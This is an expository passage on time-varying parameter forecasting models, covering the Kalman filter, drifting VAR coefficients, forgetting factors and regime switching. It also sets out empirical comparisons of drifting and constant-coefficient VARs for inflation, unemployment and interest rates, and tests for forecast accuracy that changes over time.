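An online update moves the parameters after every forecast error, but the forecaster has to choose how far to move them. A time-varying parameter model includes a rule for how the parameters change from one period to the next, and the best size for each update follows from that rule. The usual rule is a random walk, in which each new value is the old value plus a random step.

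### The Kalman filter for a drifting mean

The weekly sales example is the simplest model of this kind. Statisticians call it the local level model:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 1, and the weekly step $\eta_t$ has a variance of $q = 0.01$. The forecaster sees sales, $y_t$, but not the true mean, $\mu_t$. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, tracks the mean with two numbers: an estimate $a_t$, made before week $t$'s sales arrive, and the variance $P_t$ of the error in that estimate. Each week has three steps:

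1. Predict. The mean is as likely to step up as down, so the forecast for this week's sales is $a_t$.
2. Compare. The forecast error is $y_t - a_t$. Its variance is $P_t + 1$, where $P_t$ comes from the error in the estimate and 1 from the noise.
3. Correct. The estimate moves by a fraction $K_t$ of the forecast error. This fraction, the gain, is the share of the error variance that comes from the estimate.

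Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, write these steps as

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t+1}, \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + K_t\,(y_t - a_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = K_t + q$$

The last equation holds because the correction reduces the variance from $P_t$ to $P_t(1-K_t) = K_t$, and the next step of the mean adds $q$.

If the forecaster initially knows nothing about the mean, the first observation becomes the estimate. The table shows what happens next and, for comparison, the weight the newest observation would have in a plain average.

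| Week | Prediction variance P | Gain K | Weight in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.010 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.212 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.127 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Long run | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0 |

The filter starts out almost as a plain average. Its gain then levels off, because the drift eventually adds as much uncertainty each week as a new observation removes. Setting $P_{t+1} = P_t$ gives $K^2 + qK - q = 0$, and therefore

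$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

With $q = 0.01$, the gain is 0.095 and the prediction variance is 0.105, so the MSFE is 1.105. The best rolling window has an MSFE of 1.121.

Once the gain has settled, the correction step is exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.095$. According to Gardner's *Exponential smoothing* (2005), Robert G. Brown devised the method for the US Navy in 1944 to track submarines, and the Navy later adopted it for spare parts because it needed less stored data than moving averages. Critics long considered it ad hoc. A 1960 article by Muth was among the first to examine when its forecasts are optimal.

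The two methods still differ at the start of a series. Exponential smoothing with weights scaled to add up to one gives the tenth observation a weight of 0.151, while the filter gives it 0.127. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that such differences are largest and last longest when $q$ is small.

The gain depends on $q$ and the number of observations but not on the sales, so the filter adjusts no faster than usual after a sudden jump. A jump of one noise standard deviation adds about 5.5 to the total squared error, compared with 6.2 for the 17-week window.

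### When the assumed drift is wrong

The filter is optimal only if the forecaster knows $q$. With gain $K$ and true drift ratio $q$, the long-run variance of the gap between the estimate and the mean is $(K^2+q)/(K(2-K))$. The table compares filters and windows tuned to three values of $q$ when the true value is 0.01.

| Assumed q | Gain | MSFE of filter | Best window for assumed q | MSFE of window |
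|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 1.179 | 55 weeks | 1.207 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.105 | 17 weeks | 1.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 1.178 | 6 weeks | 1.192 |

A tenfold error in $q$, in either direction, makes the filter worse than a well-chosen window. A good estimate of the drift ratio therefore matters more than the choice between a filter and a window, although the filter does better than a window based on the same wrong ratio. When $q = 0$, the filter becomes an expanding window, whose error keeps growing.

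The filter also estimates its own uncertainty, and a wrong $q$ harms this estimate more than it harms the forecasts. With an assumed $q$ of 0.001, the filter calculates a variance of 0.032, but the actual variance is 0.179. A range meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time therefore contains it only 59% of the time.

### Drifting regression coefficients

The same rule can apply to the coefficients of a regression. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, gives the standard form:

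$$y_t = x_t'\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, Q)$$

The first equation, the measurement equation, links the inputs $x_t$ to the outcome. The second, the state equation, describes how the coefficients drift. The state covariance $Q$ corresponds to $q$. Its diagonal elements determine how far each coefficient typically moves in a period, and its off-diagonal elements determine which coefficients tend to move together. A coefficient with a variance of zero in $Q$ stays constant.

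The Kalman filter works as before, but $P_t$ is now a matrix with a variance for each coefficient and a covariance for each pair. With a single input and a noise variance of 1, each observation removes, on average, a share $P_t x_t^2/(P_t x_t^2+1)$ of the coefficient's error. If $P_t = 0.1$, the share is 9% for an input of 1, 47% for an input of 3 and 71% for an input of 5. The share is always below 100%, so a large input cannot make the coefficient overshoot, as it can with a fixed learning rate.

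When an input is zero, the estimate of its coefficient stays the same, but the variance of that estimate grows by $Q$. Suppose a shop's model has a separate coefficient for sale days, with $P_t = 0.1$ and a drift variance of 0.01 a week. After 50 weeks without a sale, the coefficient's variance is 0.6, so the update at the next sale corrects 38% of the error instead of 9%. A gradient step with a constant learning rate does not adjust for the time since the last sale.

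Forecasters assume that coefficients follow a random walk more by convention than because of evidence. They could also let coefficients return gradually towards a fixed value. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, quote Christopher Sims as saying that he and Robert Litterman tried such rules and found that the best ones were always close to a random walk.

### Vector autoregressions and changing volatility

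A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together by regressing each of them on recent values of all of them. With $M$ series and $p$ lags, it has $M(1+pM)$ coefficients. Koop and Korobilis, in *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs*, let all of these coefficients drift in four-lag models of quarterly US data. The number of distinct elements in $Q$, the covariance matrix of the shocks to the coefficients, grows very fast as series are added.

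| Series | Coefficients | Distinct elements of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 780 |
| 7 | 203 | 20,706 |
| 25 | 2,525 | 3,189,075 |

Their data cover 206 quarters, or about 5,150 numbers for the largest model.

The size of the noise may drift as well. Models with stochastic volatility usually let the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation follow a random walk, which keeps the standard deviation positive. *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (Primiceri, 2005) lets both the coefficients and the whole covariance matrix of the noise change, and its model became the standard one in macroeconomics. Kapetanios, Marcellino and Venditti (2016) explain in *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs* that if the noise grows but the model lets only the coefficients change, the larger errors may show up as false changes in the estimated coefficients.

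Ignoring changes in volatility harms forecast ranges more than point forecasts. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise in weekly sales doubles while the drift continues as before. The old gain of 0.095 then gives an MSFE of 4.25, barely above the 4.21 of the best gain, but a 95% range based on the old noise contains only 68% of outcomes. In *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, Rossi (2019) warns that a model with constant volatility may give poor forecast distributions when the true volatility varies.

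### Why the amount of drift is hard to estimate

Even a single drift variance is hard to estimate. Week-to-week changes in sales have a variance of 2.01 with the drift and 2.00 without it, but an estimate of that variance from 100 weeks of data has a standard error of about 0.35. Nearly all the evidence about $q$ therefore comes from slow swings in the series, and a short record contains few of them.

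The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the value of $q$ that makes the observed data most probable. Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, show that it often estimates $q$ as exactly zero even when the coefficients drift, which econometricians call the pile-up problem. For trend growth in postwar American output per person, maximum likelihood implied no change, while the upper part of the range from Stock and Watson's alternative method allowed for some.

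For VARs, most researchers use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior that describes which values are plausible beforehand. A simulation draws the coefficients given the volatilities and $Q$, then the volatilities given the rest, then $Q$, and repeats. Koop and Korobilis note that the simulation typically needs tens of thousands of draws, and that a forecaster who tests the model must rerun it at every forecast origin.

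With so little evidence about $Q$, the prior can largely determine the result. A prior that allows large steps lets the coefficients fit noise, and a tight one keeps them nearly constant. Hardy and Korobilis find that the standard VAR leaves most coefficients virtually unchanged over time. Its intercepts were much flatter than those from local level models with stochastic volatility, fitted to each series separately. They also note that fitting ordinary VARs separately to the years before and after the mid-1980s gives much larger shifts than Primiceri's estimates do. Some of that difference must be sampling error, since each half of the data gives a noisier estimate, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat flat coefficients as evidence of a stable economy.

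### Restraining the drift

Goulet Coulombe shows that the random-walk model is equivalent to a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. In the sales example, the estimated means minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - \mu_t)^2 + \frac{1}{q}\sum_t (\mu_t - \mu_{t-1})^2$$

With $q = 0.01$, the penalty on each squared step is 100. If the starting value carries no penalty, the last mean in the solution equals the Kalman filter's estimate after the last observation. The forecaster can then choose the penalty by cross-validation, which avoids the pile-up problem of maximum likelihood but does not make up for the limited evidence in a short series.

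The method is also fast. A VAR with five series and six lags has 31 coefficients per equation, so over 300 periods each equation has 9,300 values to estimate. Goulet Coulombe rearranges the problem so that the computer inverts only a 300 × 300 matrix, and fitting the whole model takes about ten seconds, including cross-validation. Because a single penalty treats every coefficient alike, a second step measures how much each coefficient moved in the first fit and penalises the more stable ones more heavily.

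Larger models need stronger penalties to forecast well, and Goulet Coulombe concludes that there is little hope of finding much drift in them. One remedy is to let only some coefficients vary, and another is to let many of them move together. *Reduced rank time varying vector autoregressions* restricts $Q$ so that a few random steps drive all the coefficients, and *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) applies the same idea to the volatilities too. If three common factors drive 203 coefficients, the forecaster has to estimate three paths and how strongly each coefficient follows them, instead of 203 separate paths. The restriction works badly if an important coefficient changes on its own.

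The restraint can also vary over time. The software described in *dsp* (2026) gives each coefficient its own step variance, whose logarithm follows a separate random process. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that such a prior smooths strongly in quiet periods but lets the coefficients move around major events. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) develops a version in which the strength of the restraint switches between regimes. These priors address the main weakness of a constant $q$, which makes the filter adjust at the same speed in calm and turbulent times. However, this requires estimating from the same data when the steps were large.

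### Forgetting factors

Koop and Korobilis avoid estimating $Q$ altogether. It enters the Kalman filter only in the prediction step, where it increases the variance left over from the previous period, $P_{t-1|t-1}$. They replace that addition with a division by a forgetting factor $\lambda$, a number slightly below 1:

$$P_{t|t-1} = P_{t-1|t-1} + Q \quad \text{becomes} \quad P_{t|t-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P_{t-1|t-1}$$

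An observation from $j$ periods ago then has a weight of $\lambda^j$, as in the recursive least squares of the previous section. With quarterly data and $\lambda = 0.99$, data from five years ago still have about 80% of the weight of the latest quarter. The noise covariance also comes from an exponentially weighted average of past squared errors, so estimating the coefficients requires no simulation.

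Choosing $\lambda$ still amounts to choosing the drift ratio. In the sales example, the long-run gain is $1-\lambda$, so the best forgetting factor is 0.905. The common choice of 0.99 assumes very slow change, with a drift ratio of only 0.0001. When the true ratio is 0.01, using 0.99 gives an MSFE of 1.51. Koop and Korobilis note that 0.99 allows about as much drift as an influential tight prior by Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent.

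They also try a factor that falls from 1 towards 0.96 as the latest forecast errors grow, so the model discounts older data faster after large errors. In their smallest model, the factor came close to 0.96 around stock market crashes, oil shocks and recessions. A varying factor responds to a break faster than a fixed one, but a single outlier also produces a large error and causes the model to discard useful data.

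Forgetting factors work poorly for inputs that are rarely active. In the sale-day example, a factor of 0.905 multiplies the coefficient's variance by 147 over 50 weeks without a sale. The next sale would then correct 94% of the error, compared with 38% under the random walk, so that day's noise would replace nearly everything the model had learned from earlier sales. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* is a recent example of forecasters cautiously applying the approach, which is flexible in principle.

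All the VARs in that 2026 paper have a forgetting factor, but the factor is 1 for those in its forecasting pool, which keeps their coefficients constant.

### Switching regimes and breaks

A random walk suits gradual change. *A class of time varying parameter structural VARs* identifies the Markov-switching models of Christopher Sims and Tao Zha as a second main line of research. In these models, the parameters alternate between a few sets of values, called regimes, with a fixed probability of a switch in each period. The forecaster doesn't observe the current regime, so the model calculates the probability of each one from the data and weights the regimes' forecasts by those probabilities.

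Suppose mean sales are either 0 or 1, in units of the noise standard deviation, with a 2% chance of a switch each week. The mean has been 0 for a long time and then rises to 1. If sales equal the new mean exactly every week, the switching model's forecast is 0.48 after five weeks and 0.88 after ten, compared with 0.39 and 0.63 for the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.095. The switching model responds faster because it already includes an estimate of the new mean and only has to update the probability that the switch has happened. If the mean rises to 2 instead, a level not included in the switching model, that model's forecast stays below 1 until someone refits it, whereas the filter's forecast gradually approaches 2.

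Break models let parameters jump to new levels and keep them constant between jumps. This describes a structural break better than a random walk does, but each new value must be estimated from the few observations since the break. The best constant gain and the best rolling window are the same for rare jumps as for a random walk with the same average drift ratio. A model that identifies the jumps correctly could do better by adjusting quickly after each one and averaging more data in between.

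### Kernel weights and the link with retraining

Kapetanios and colleagues specify no rule for the drift. They re-estimate the coefficients at each date by weighted least squares, with weights that fall with distance in time along a bell-shaped curve, the kernel:

$$\hat{\beta}_t = \Big(\sum_j w_{j,t}\,x_j x_j'\Big)^{-1}\sum_j w_{j,t}\,x_j y_j, \qquad w_{j,t} \propto e^{-(j-t)^2/2H^2}$$

The bandwidth $H$ determines how quickly the weights fall. For forecasting, later observations get no weight. This is retraining at every period, with a window in which the weights decline gradually instead of dropping abruptly to zero.

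The Kalman filter has a kernel too. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) shows that a filter with a steady gain $K$ is the same as an exponential kernel with a bandwidth of $-1/\ln(1-K)$ periods. For weekly sales, the three sets of weights give similar results:

| Weights on past sales | Best setting | MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, then zero (rolling window) | 17 weeks | 1.121 |
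| Bell-shaped kernel | H = 11 weeks | 1.108 |
| Exponential (Kalman filter) | 10 weeks | 1.105 |

Goulet Coulombe concludes that, in general, assuming a rule for the drift means implicitly assuming a kernel. A forecaster can therefore use a random walk without believing that the coefficients literally follow one. The rule still has practical advantages. It lets each coefficient drift at its own speed, which is hard to build into a kernel that weights whole observations, and it provides a forecast of next period's coefficients and their uncertainty.

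Kapetanios and colleagues compared their kernel estimator with the forgetting-factor filter on simulated VARs of 7 and 15 series, with 100 to 200 observations. When the coefficients followed a random walk, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the filter was at most 2% better. The kernel estimator was more accurate when the coefficients changed abruptly about once every 40 periods, and it was up to about 15% better when the coefficients followed a sine wave in the larger model.

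They attribute this to the filter's dependence on the random-walk assumption. But they acknowledge that a forgetting factor is a form of exponential weighting, so the assumption is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They averaged their own forecasts over many bandwidths and penalties, and the penalties restrained the coefficients at every date. The filter's prior applied only to the starting values, so its influence faded as data accumulated. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from averaging and from restraining the coefficients throughout, both of which a forecaster could also do with a filter.

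## Drifting coefficients against re-estimated ones in economic forecasting

Researchers know how the coefficients move in a simulation, but nobody knows whether the real relations between inflation, unemployment and interest rates drift, jump or stay constant. Macroeconomists have therefore run vector autoregressions (VARs) with drifting coefficients and VARs with constant coefficients on the same series. They re-estimate both kinds every quarter, so the comparison shows whether modelling drift improves forecasts beyond what regular retraining achieves.

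### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2009) forecast US inflation, the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate from one quarter to three years ahead. They compared Primiceri's VAR, in which both the coefficients and the volatility drift, with VARs that hold both constant. They fitted the constant VARs to either an expanding window starting in 1948 or a rolling ten-year window.

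The first forecasts used data up to the end of 1969, and the last used data up to 2007. For each forecast, the models received only the figures available at the time. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a test on revised data would give the models information that no forecaster had.

The table shows each model's MSFE divided by that of a naïve forecast. The naïve forecast leaves unemployment and the interest rate unchanged, and sets inflation to its average over the last four quarters. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the naïve forecast.

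| Series and horizon | Drifting, 1970–2007 | Expanding | Rolling | Drifting, 1985–2007 | Expanding | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Inflation, 1 year | 0.62 | 1.37 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 2.22 | 2.64 |
| Inflation, 2 years | 0.66 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 3.03 | 3.11 |
| Inflation, 3 years | 0.72 | 1.93 | 1.60 | 0.52 | 3.47 | 2.51 |
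| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment, 2 years | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Unemployment, 3 years | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Interest rate, 1 quarter | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Interest rate, 1 year | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
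| Interest rate, 2 years | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Interest rate, 3 years | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.13 |

Drifting coefficients helped most with inflation. At horizons of one year or more, the drifting VAR's error was less than half the expanding VAR's. For interest rates, the gain over the full period was 2% to 18%. For unemployment, the expanding VAR was better at every horizon over the full period, and by a wide margin at two and three years. D'Agostino and colleagues write that the drifting VAR gave the most accurate forecasts of all three series after 1985, but in their own figures it did not do so for unemployment at two and three years or for interest rates at one and two years.

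They conclude that drifting models detect changes in the permanent level of inflation and interest rates sooner. The long-range forecasts of a stable VAR with constant coefficients converge to a fixed average. In the 1990s, an expanding window still included the high inflation of the 1970s, so that average was probably too high.

Drifting coefficients also helped in models that used only inflation's own past, cutting the relative error one year ahead from 1.17 to 0.88. Adding unemployment and the interest rate improved the forecasts only when the model could adapt. It cut the error further, to 0.62, in the model with drifting coefficients, but raised it from 1.17 to 1.37 in the model with constant coefficients and an expanding window.

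The rolling VAR could adapt too, but its ten-year window provided only 40 quarterly observations to estimate the seven coefficients in each equation. It forecast inflation more accurately than the expanding VAR over the full period, but was less accurate for the other two series. A longer window might have improved its forecasts.

### How much the result depends on the prior

When D'Agostino and colleagues made the scale of their prior for the drift ten times smaller, the relative error of forecasts one year ahead rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for inflation and fell from 0.78 to 0.70 for unemployment. The average over the three series hardly changed. Faster drift evidently suited inflation better than unemployment, so using a single scale for both was a compromise.

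They also discarded explosive coefficients, which make forecasts grow without limit. If a model multiplies the latest deviation from the average by 0.95 each quarter, 54% of it remains after three years, whereas multiplying by 1.05 makes it grow by 80%. Some of the coefficient sets drawn in the Bayesian simulation are explosive, and keeping them raised the average relative error three years ahead from 0.72 to 0.95, and the error for the interest rate from 0.84 to 1.21. The drifting VAR still forecast inflation far better than the expanding one, but much of its accuracy at long horizons depended on discarding the explosive coefficients.

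### Changing volatility or changing coefficients

The drifting VAR differed from its rivals in both its coefficients and its volatility. D'Agostino and colleagues did not test a version in which only the volatility changed. When they fitted the model to the whole sample, about four of its 21 coefficients fluctuated markedly, as did the volatility of all three series.

Volatility affects a point forecast only indirectly, by changing how far each observation moves the estimates. In the weekly sales example, suppose one week's sales miss the forecast by ten noise standard deviations. With the usual gain of 0.095, the estimated mean moves by 0.95 and takes weeks to recover. If the model set that week's noise variance to 100, the estimate would move by only 0.01. The smaller move is better if the miss is an outlier, but bad if the mean has jumped by ten.

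Koop and Korobilis come closer to separating the two effects. They forecast US output growth, inflation and the interest rate from 1975 to mid-2010 with VARs of 3, 7 and 25 series, and let the coefficients and the volatility change separately. The table shows results for forecasts one quarter ahead. Squared errors are relative to those of their preferred method, which switches between the three sizes of drifting VAR according to recent accuracy. The log score is the sum of the log probability densities that the forecasts assigned to the actual outcomes. It is also relative to that method, and higher is better.

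| Model | Output growth | Inflation | Interest rate | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 series, constant, no prior | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.76 | −52.9 |
| 3 series, constant, with prior | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.25 | −47.4 |
| 3 series, changing volatility only | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.19 | −6.2 |
| 3 series, changing volatility and coefficients | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.16 | −6.0 |
| 25 series, constant, with prior | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 | −50.3 |
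| 25 series, changing volatility only | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.07 | −17.3 |
| 25 series, changing volatility and coefficients | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | −16.1 |

In the small model, changing volatility raised the log score by 41 points over 142 quarters, so the forecast density at the actual outcomes was about a third higher on average. Drifting coefficients added only 0.2 points. At horizons of one and two years, models with constant coefficients and changing volatility had better log scores than models with drifting coefficients at all three sizes. For point forecasts, the prior mattered more than changing volatility or drifting coefficients. It cut the small model's interest rate error from 1.76 to 1.25.

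Letting the coefficients drift lowered the squared errors of the 25-series model by 2% to 6%, compared with letting only the volatility change. But its forecasts of output were still only as good as those of the large model with constant coefficients and volatility.

These results look much less favourable to drifting coefficients than those of D'Agostino and colleagues. One likely reason is that Koop and Korobilis forecast changes in inflation and the interest rate, not their levels. Taking changes removes most of the slow movement in the average, which the drifting VAR seems to have captured best. Koop and Korobilis also used a forgetting factor of 0.99, which allows little drift.

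Other evidence on the coefficients is mixed. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) keeps the autoregressive coefficients constant, partly because Sims and Zha found clear changes in volatility but very little change in those coefficients. *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the same model of American inflation. One standard simulation method gives a value of 0.014 for the parameter that governs drift in the intercept and 0.001 for the one that governs drift in the coefficient on the previous value of inflation. Two other methods give 0.000001 for the intercept, which means the intercept is practically constant.

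### Sixty series, one at a time

Three series are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly American series from 1959 to 2011. Each model forecast a series from its own past values. Some models estimated breaks explicitly or let coefficients drift, and most others were regressions re-estimated on rolling or expanding windows.

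A model with breaks or drift had the lowest squared error one period ahead for about 85% of the quarterly series and two thirds of the monthly ones, but the margins were usually below 5% and the average difference was not statistically significant. Models with drifting coefficients had the lowest error for 10 of the 39 quarterly series. The comparison chose the best model from each group in hindsight, which favours the group with more models, in this case the one with breaks or drift.

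For whole forecast distributions, the ranking was the opposite. The simpler group did better for about 80% of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones. A regression on just the last five years was the most frequent winner for quarterly data. The parameter that changed most in these series was the variance of the noise, and a short window re-estimates that variance quickly. Several of the break models, by contrast, could change the variance only at the same dates as the coefficients. (The simpler group was not entirely free of drift, since it included a local level model with changing volatility.)

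Bauwens and colleagues conclude that no method works best for all series and that forecasters should tailor the model to the series. This is hard to do without a long record, because differences of a few percent between methods are difficult to tell from luck.

### More recent comparisons

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, measured how much of the gains might be due to luck. They compared Primiceri's model with a constant version, refitting both on rolling 30-year windows, and forecast output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate (the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight) from 1991 to 2019. Each gain in the table comes with a 90% confidence band. Where a comparison covers several horizons or series, the bands allow for some results looking good by chance.

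| Forecast | Gain from drift | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| All series and horizons, point forecasts | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| All series and horizons, distributions | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| All series, one quarter ahead, point forecasts | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
| Federal funds rate, one quarter ahead, point forecasts | 32.2% | 11.1% to 53.2% |
| Output growth, one quarter ahead, point forecasts | 5.4% | −12% to 22.7% |

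The clear gains were at short horizons and mostly for the interest rate. The constant-coefficient version also held volatility constant, so the gains again combine the effects of letting coefficients and volatility change. The wide bands are also a reason for caution about earlier results. D'Agostino and colleagues tested 38 years, which contain fewer than 13 non-overlapping three-year periods, and their tables give no margin of error.

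These four comparisons all end before 2020, so they don't show how drifting coefficients would have performed during the pandemic or the inflation that followed. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) does cover 2020 and 2021, but it compares ways of modelling volatility. One quarter ahead, its new models were slightly less accurate than the benchmark for most series when the pandemic began, then quickly became much more accurate. In year-ahead forecasts, the same reversal came three quarters later for several series. Which model looks better over such a short period therefore depends on when the test ends.

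### Why a break need not change accuracy

Rossi argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. Suppose sales depend on one input, $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ varies around zero, and a forecaster always uses a coefficient of 0.5. The expected squared error is

$$\text{MSFE} = (\beta - 0.5)^2\,\text{var}(x) + \text{var}(\varepsilon)$$

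| Situation | True β | Variance of x | Variance of noise | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient doubles, noise falls | 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the noise changes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

When the coefficient doubles, the forecast error increases by 0.25, but a drop in noise offsets this exactly. When only the noise changes, the error rises by half even though the coefficient is still correct.

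The ranking of two models can also change while the coefficient stays the same. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, the input and the noise both have variance 1, and the forecaster estimates $\beta$ from the last 20 observations. Including the input lowers the expected squared error by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, but estimating its coefficient adds about $1/20 = 0.05$, so the model without the input is slightly better. If the variance of the input rises to 4, including it lowers the error by 0.16. Once all 20 observations come from after the rise, estimating the coefficient still adds only about 0.05, so the model with the input is better.

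Rossi concludes that forecasters should test accuracy directly instead of testing for breaks in the parameters, and warns that modelling drift explicitly may not improve forecasts even if it improves the fit to past data. This is good advice for judging a model, but a forecast with stable accuracy may still be improved by adapting. In the second row of the table, the error stays at 1.00, but a forecaster who learned the new coefficient could reduce it to 0.75.

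### Averages that hide a reversal

An average over the whole test period can hide a change in the ranking. For unemployment one year ahead, the expanding VAR of D'Agostino and colleagues beat the drifting one over 1970–2007, with 0.67 against 0.78. From 1985 onwards, the drifting VAR was better, with 0.88 against 0.97. Judging by their figures, the years before 1985 produced about four fifths of the naïve forecast's total squared error, so the overall ranking largely reflects those years.

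In the extreme case, opposite differences in accuracy cancel out in the average. Suppose model A's squared error is lower than model B's by an average of 0.5 for 40 quarters, then higher by an average of 0.5 for the next 40. The average difference over all 80 quarters is zero. But if the quarterly differences have a standard deviation of 1 around each half's mean, the average for each half has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference within each half is clear, at about three standard errors from zero.

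Raffaella Giacomini and Rossi proposed two tests for such cases in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010). The Fluctuation test works as follows:

1. For each forecast, subtract one model's squared error from the other's.
2. Average these differences over a rolling window and divide by the standard error.
3. Move the window through the test period and compare the largest value with a critical value that allows for the many windows tried.

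The One-time Reversal test is meant for a single large switch. It splits the test period at each possible date, tests whether the average difference is zero in both parts, and takes the strongest result. It also estimates when the switch happened.

Rossi uses the Fluctuation test to compare two models' monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One model predicts the change in the rate from the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other predicts no change. Over the whole period, their mean squared forecast errors were 0.0249 and 0.0245, a difference that was not significant in conventional tests. The Fluctuation test showed that the interest rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

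Testing a single set of forecasts over local windows can also reveal errors that cancel out over the full period. The inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve and of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A conventional test did not detect systematic error in either set, with p-values of about 0.8 for both, but a rolling version of the test detected it in both.

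In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu argue that the standard test of equal accuracy also detects differences too rarely, even in average accuracy, when relative accuracy changes over time. If the two averages are equal, the test should reject equality at the chosen rate, such as 5%, but in large samples it almost never does. In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2015) suggest replacing Giacomini and Rossi's tests with established tests for structural breaks, applied to the differences in squared error.

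These tests work in hindsight, whereas a forecaster has to choose a model for the next quarter. In the example with models A and B, a forecaster who uses the model with the lower average error over the last 40 quarters would typically switch from A to B about 20 quarters after the reversal, because it takes that long for the window to contain as many bad quarters for A as good ones. With a shorter window, the forecaster would switch sooner after the reversal but would also switch more often because of noise alone.

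## Coefficients that move with observed indicators

A forecaster who updates a model from its past errors learns of a change only after it has made some forecasts worse. Some researchers therefore make the coefficients a function of indicators that may signal the change earlier, such as credit spreads. When a financial crisis begins, these spreads can jump within days, long before there are enough new output figures to re-estimate a regression.

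Hardy and Korobilis object to the usual random walk because it adapts slowly to abrupt change, and because the strong priors that VARs need leave most coefficients almost constant.

### From a random walk to an ordinary regression

Their alternative, the adaptively-varying parameter VAR, replaces the random step with a multiple of observed indicators:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \gamma Z_{t-1}$$

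$Z_{t-1}$ holds last period's values of the indicators, and $\gamma$ determines how far each one moves each coefficient.

Suppose a shop forecasts how much a discount will raise its coffee sales. At first, each 1% off the price raises sales by 3%. The only indicator is the number of promotions at rival shops, measured in standard deviations from its average, and $\gamma = -0.5$.

| Week | Indicator Z | Running total C of earlier weeks | Coefficient 3 − 0.5C |
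|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The coefficient in any week is its starting value $\theta_1$ plus $\gamma$ times the running total $C_t = Z_1 + \cdots + Z_{t-1}$. Substituting this into the sales equation $y_t = \theta_t x_t + \varepsilon_t$ gives

$$y_t = \theta_1 x_t + \gamma\,(C_t x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

This is an ordinary regression with two inputs, the discount and the discount multiplied by the running total (an interaction term). The forecaster can compute both inputs from the data and has to estimate only two constants, which doesn't require a Kalman filter. For a 10% discount in week 4, the forecast is 3 × 10 − 0.5 × 40, a rise of 10%.

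The coefficient changes one week after the indicator does, whether or not the forecasts have been accurate. It stays at its new level when the indicator returns to average, and rises again only if rivals run fewer promotions than usual.

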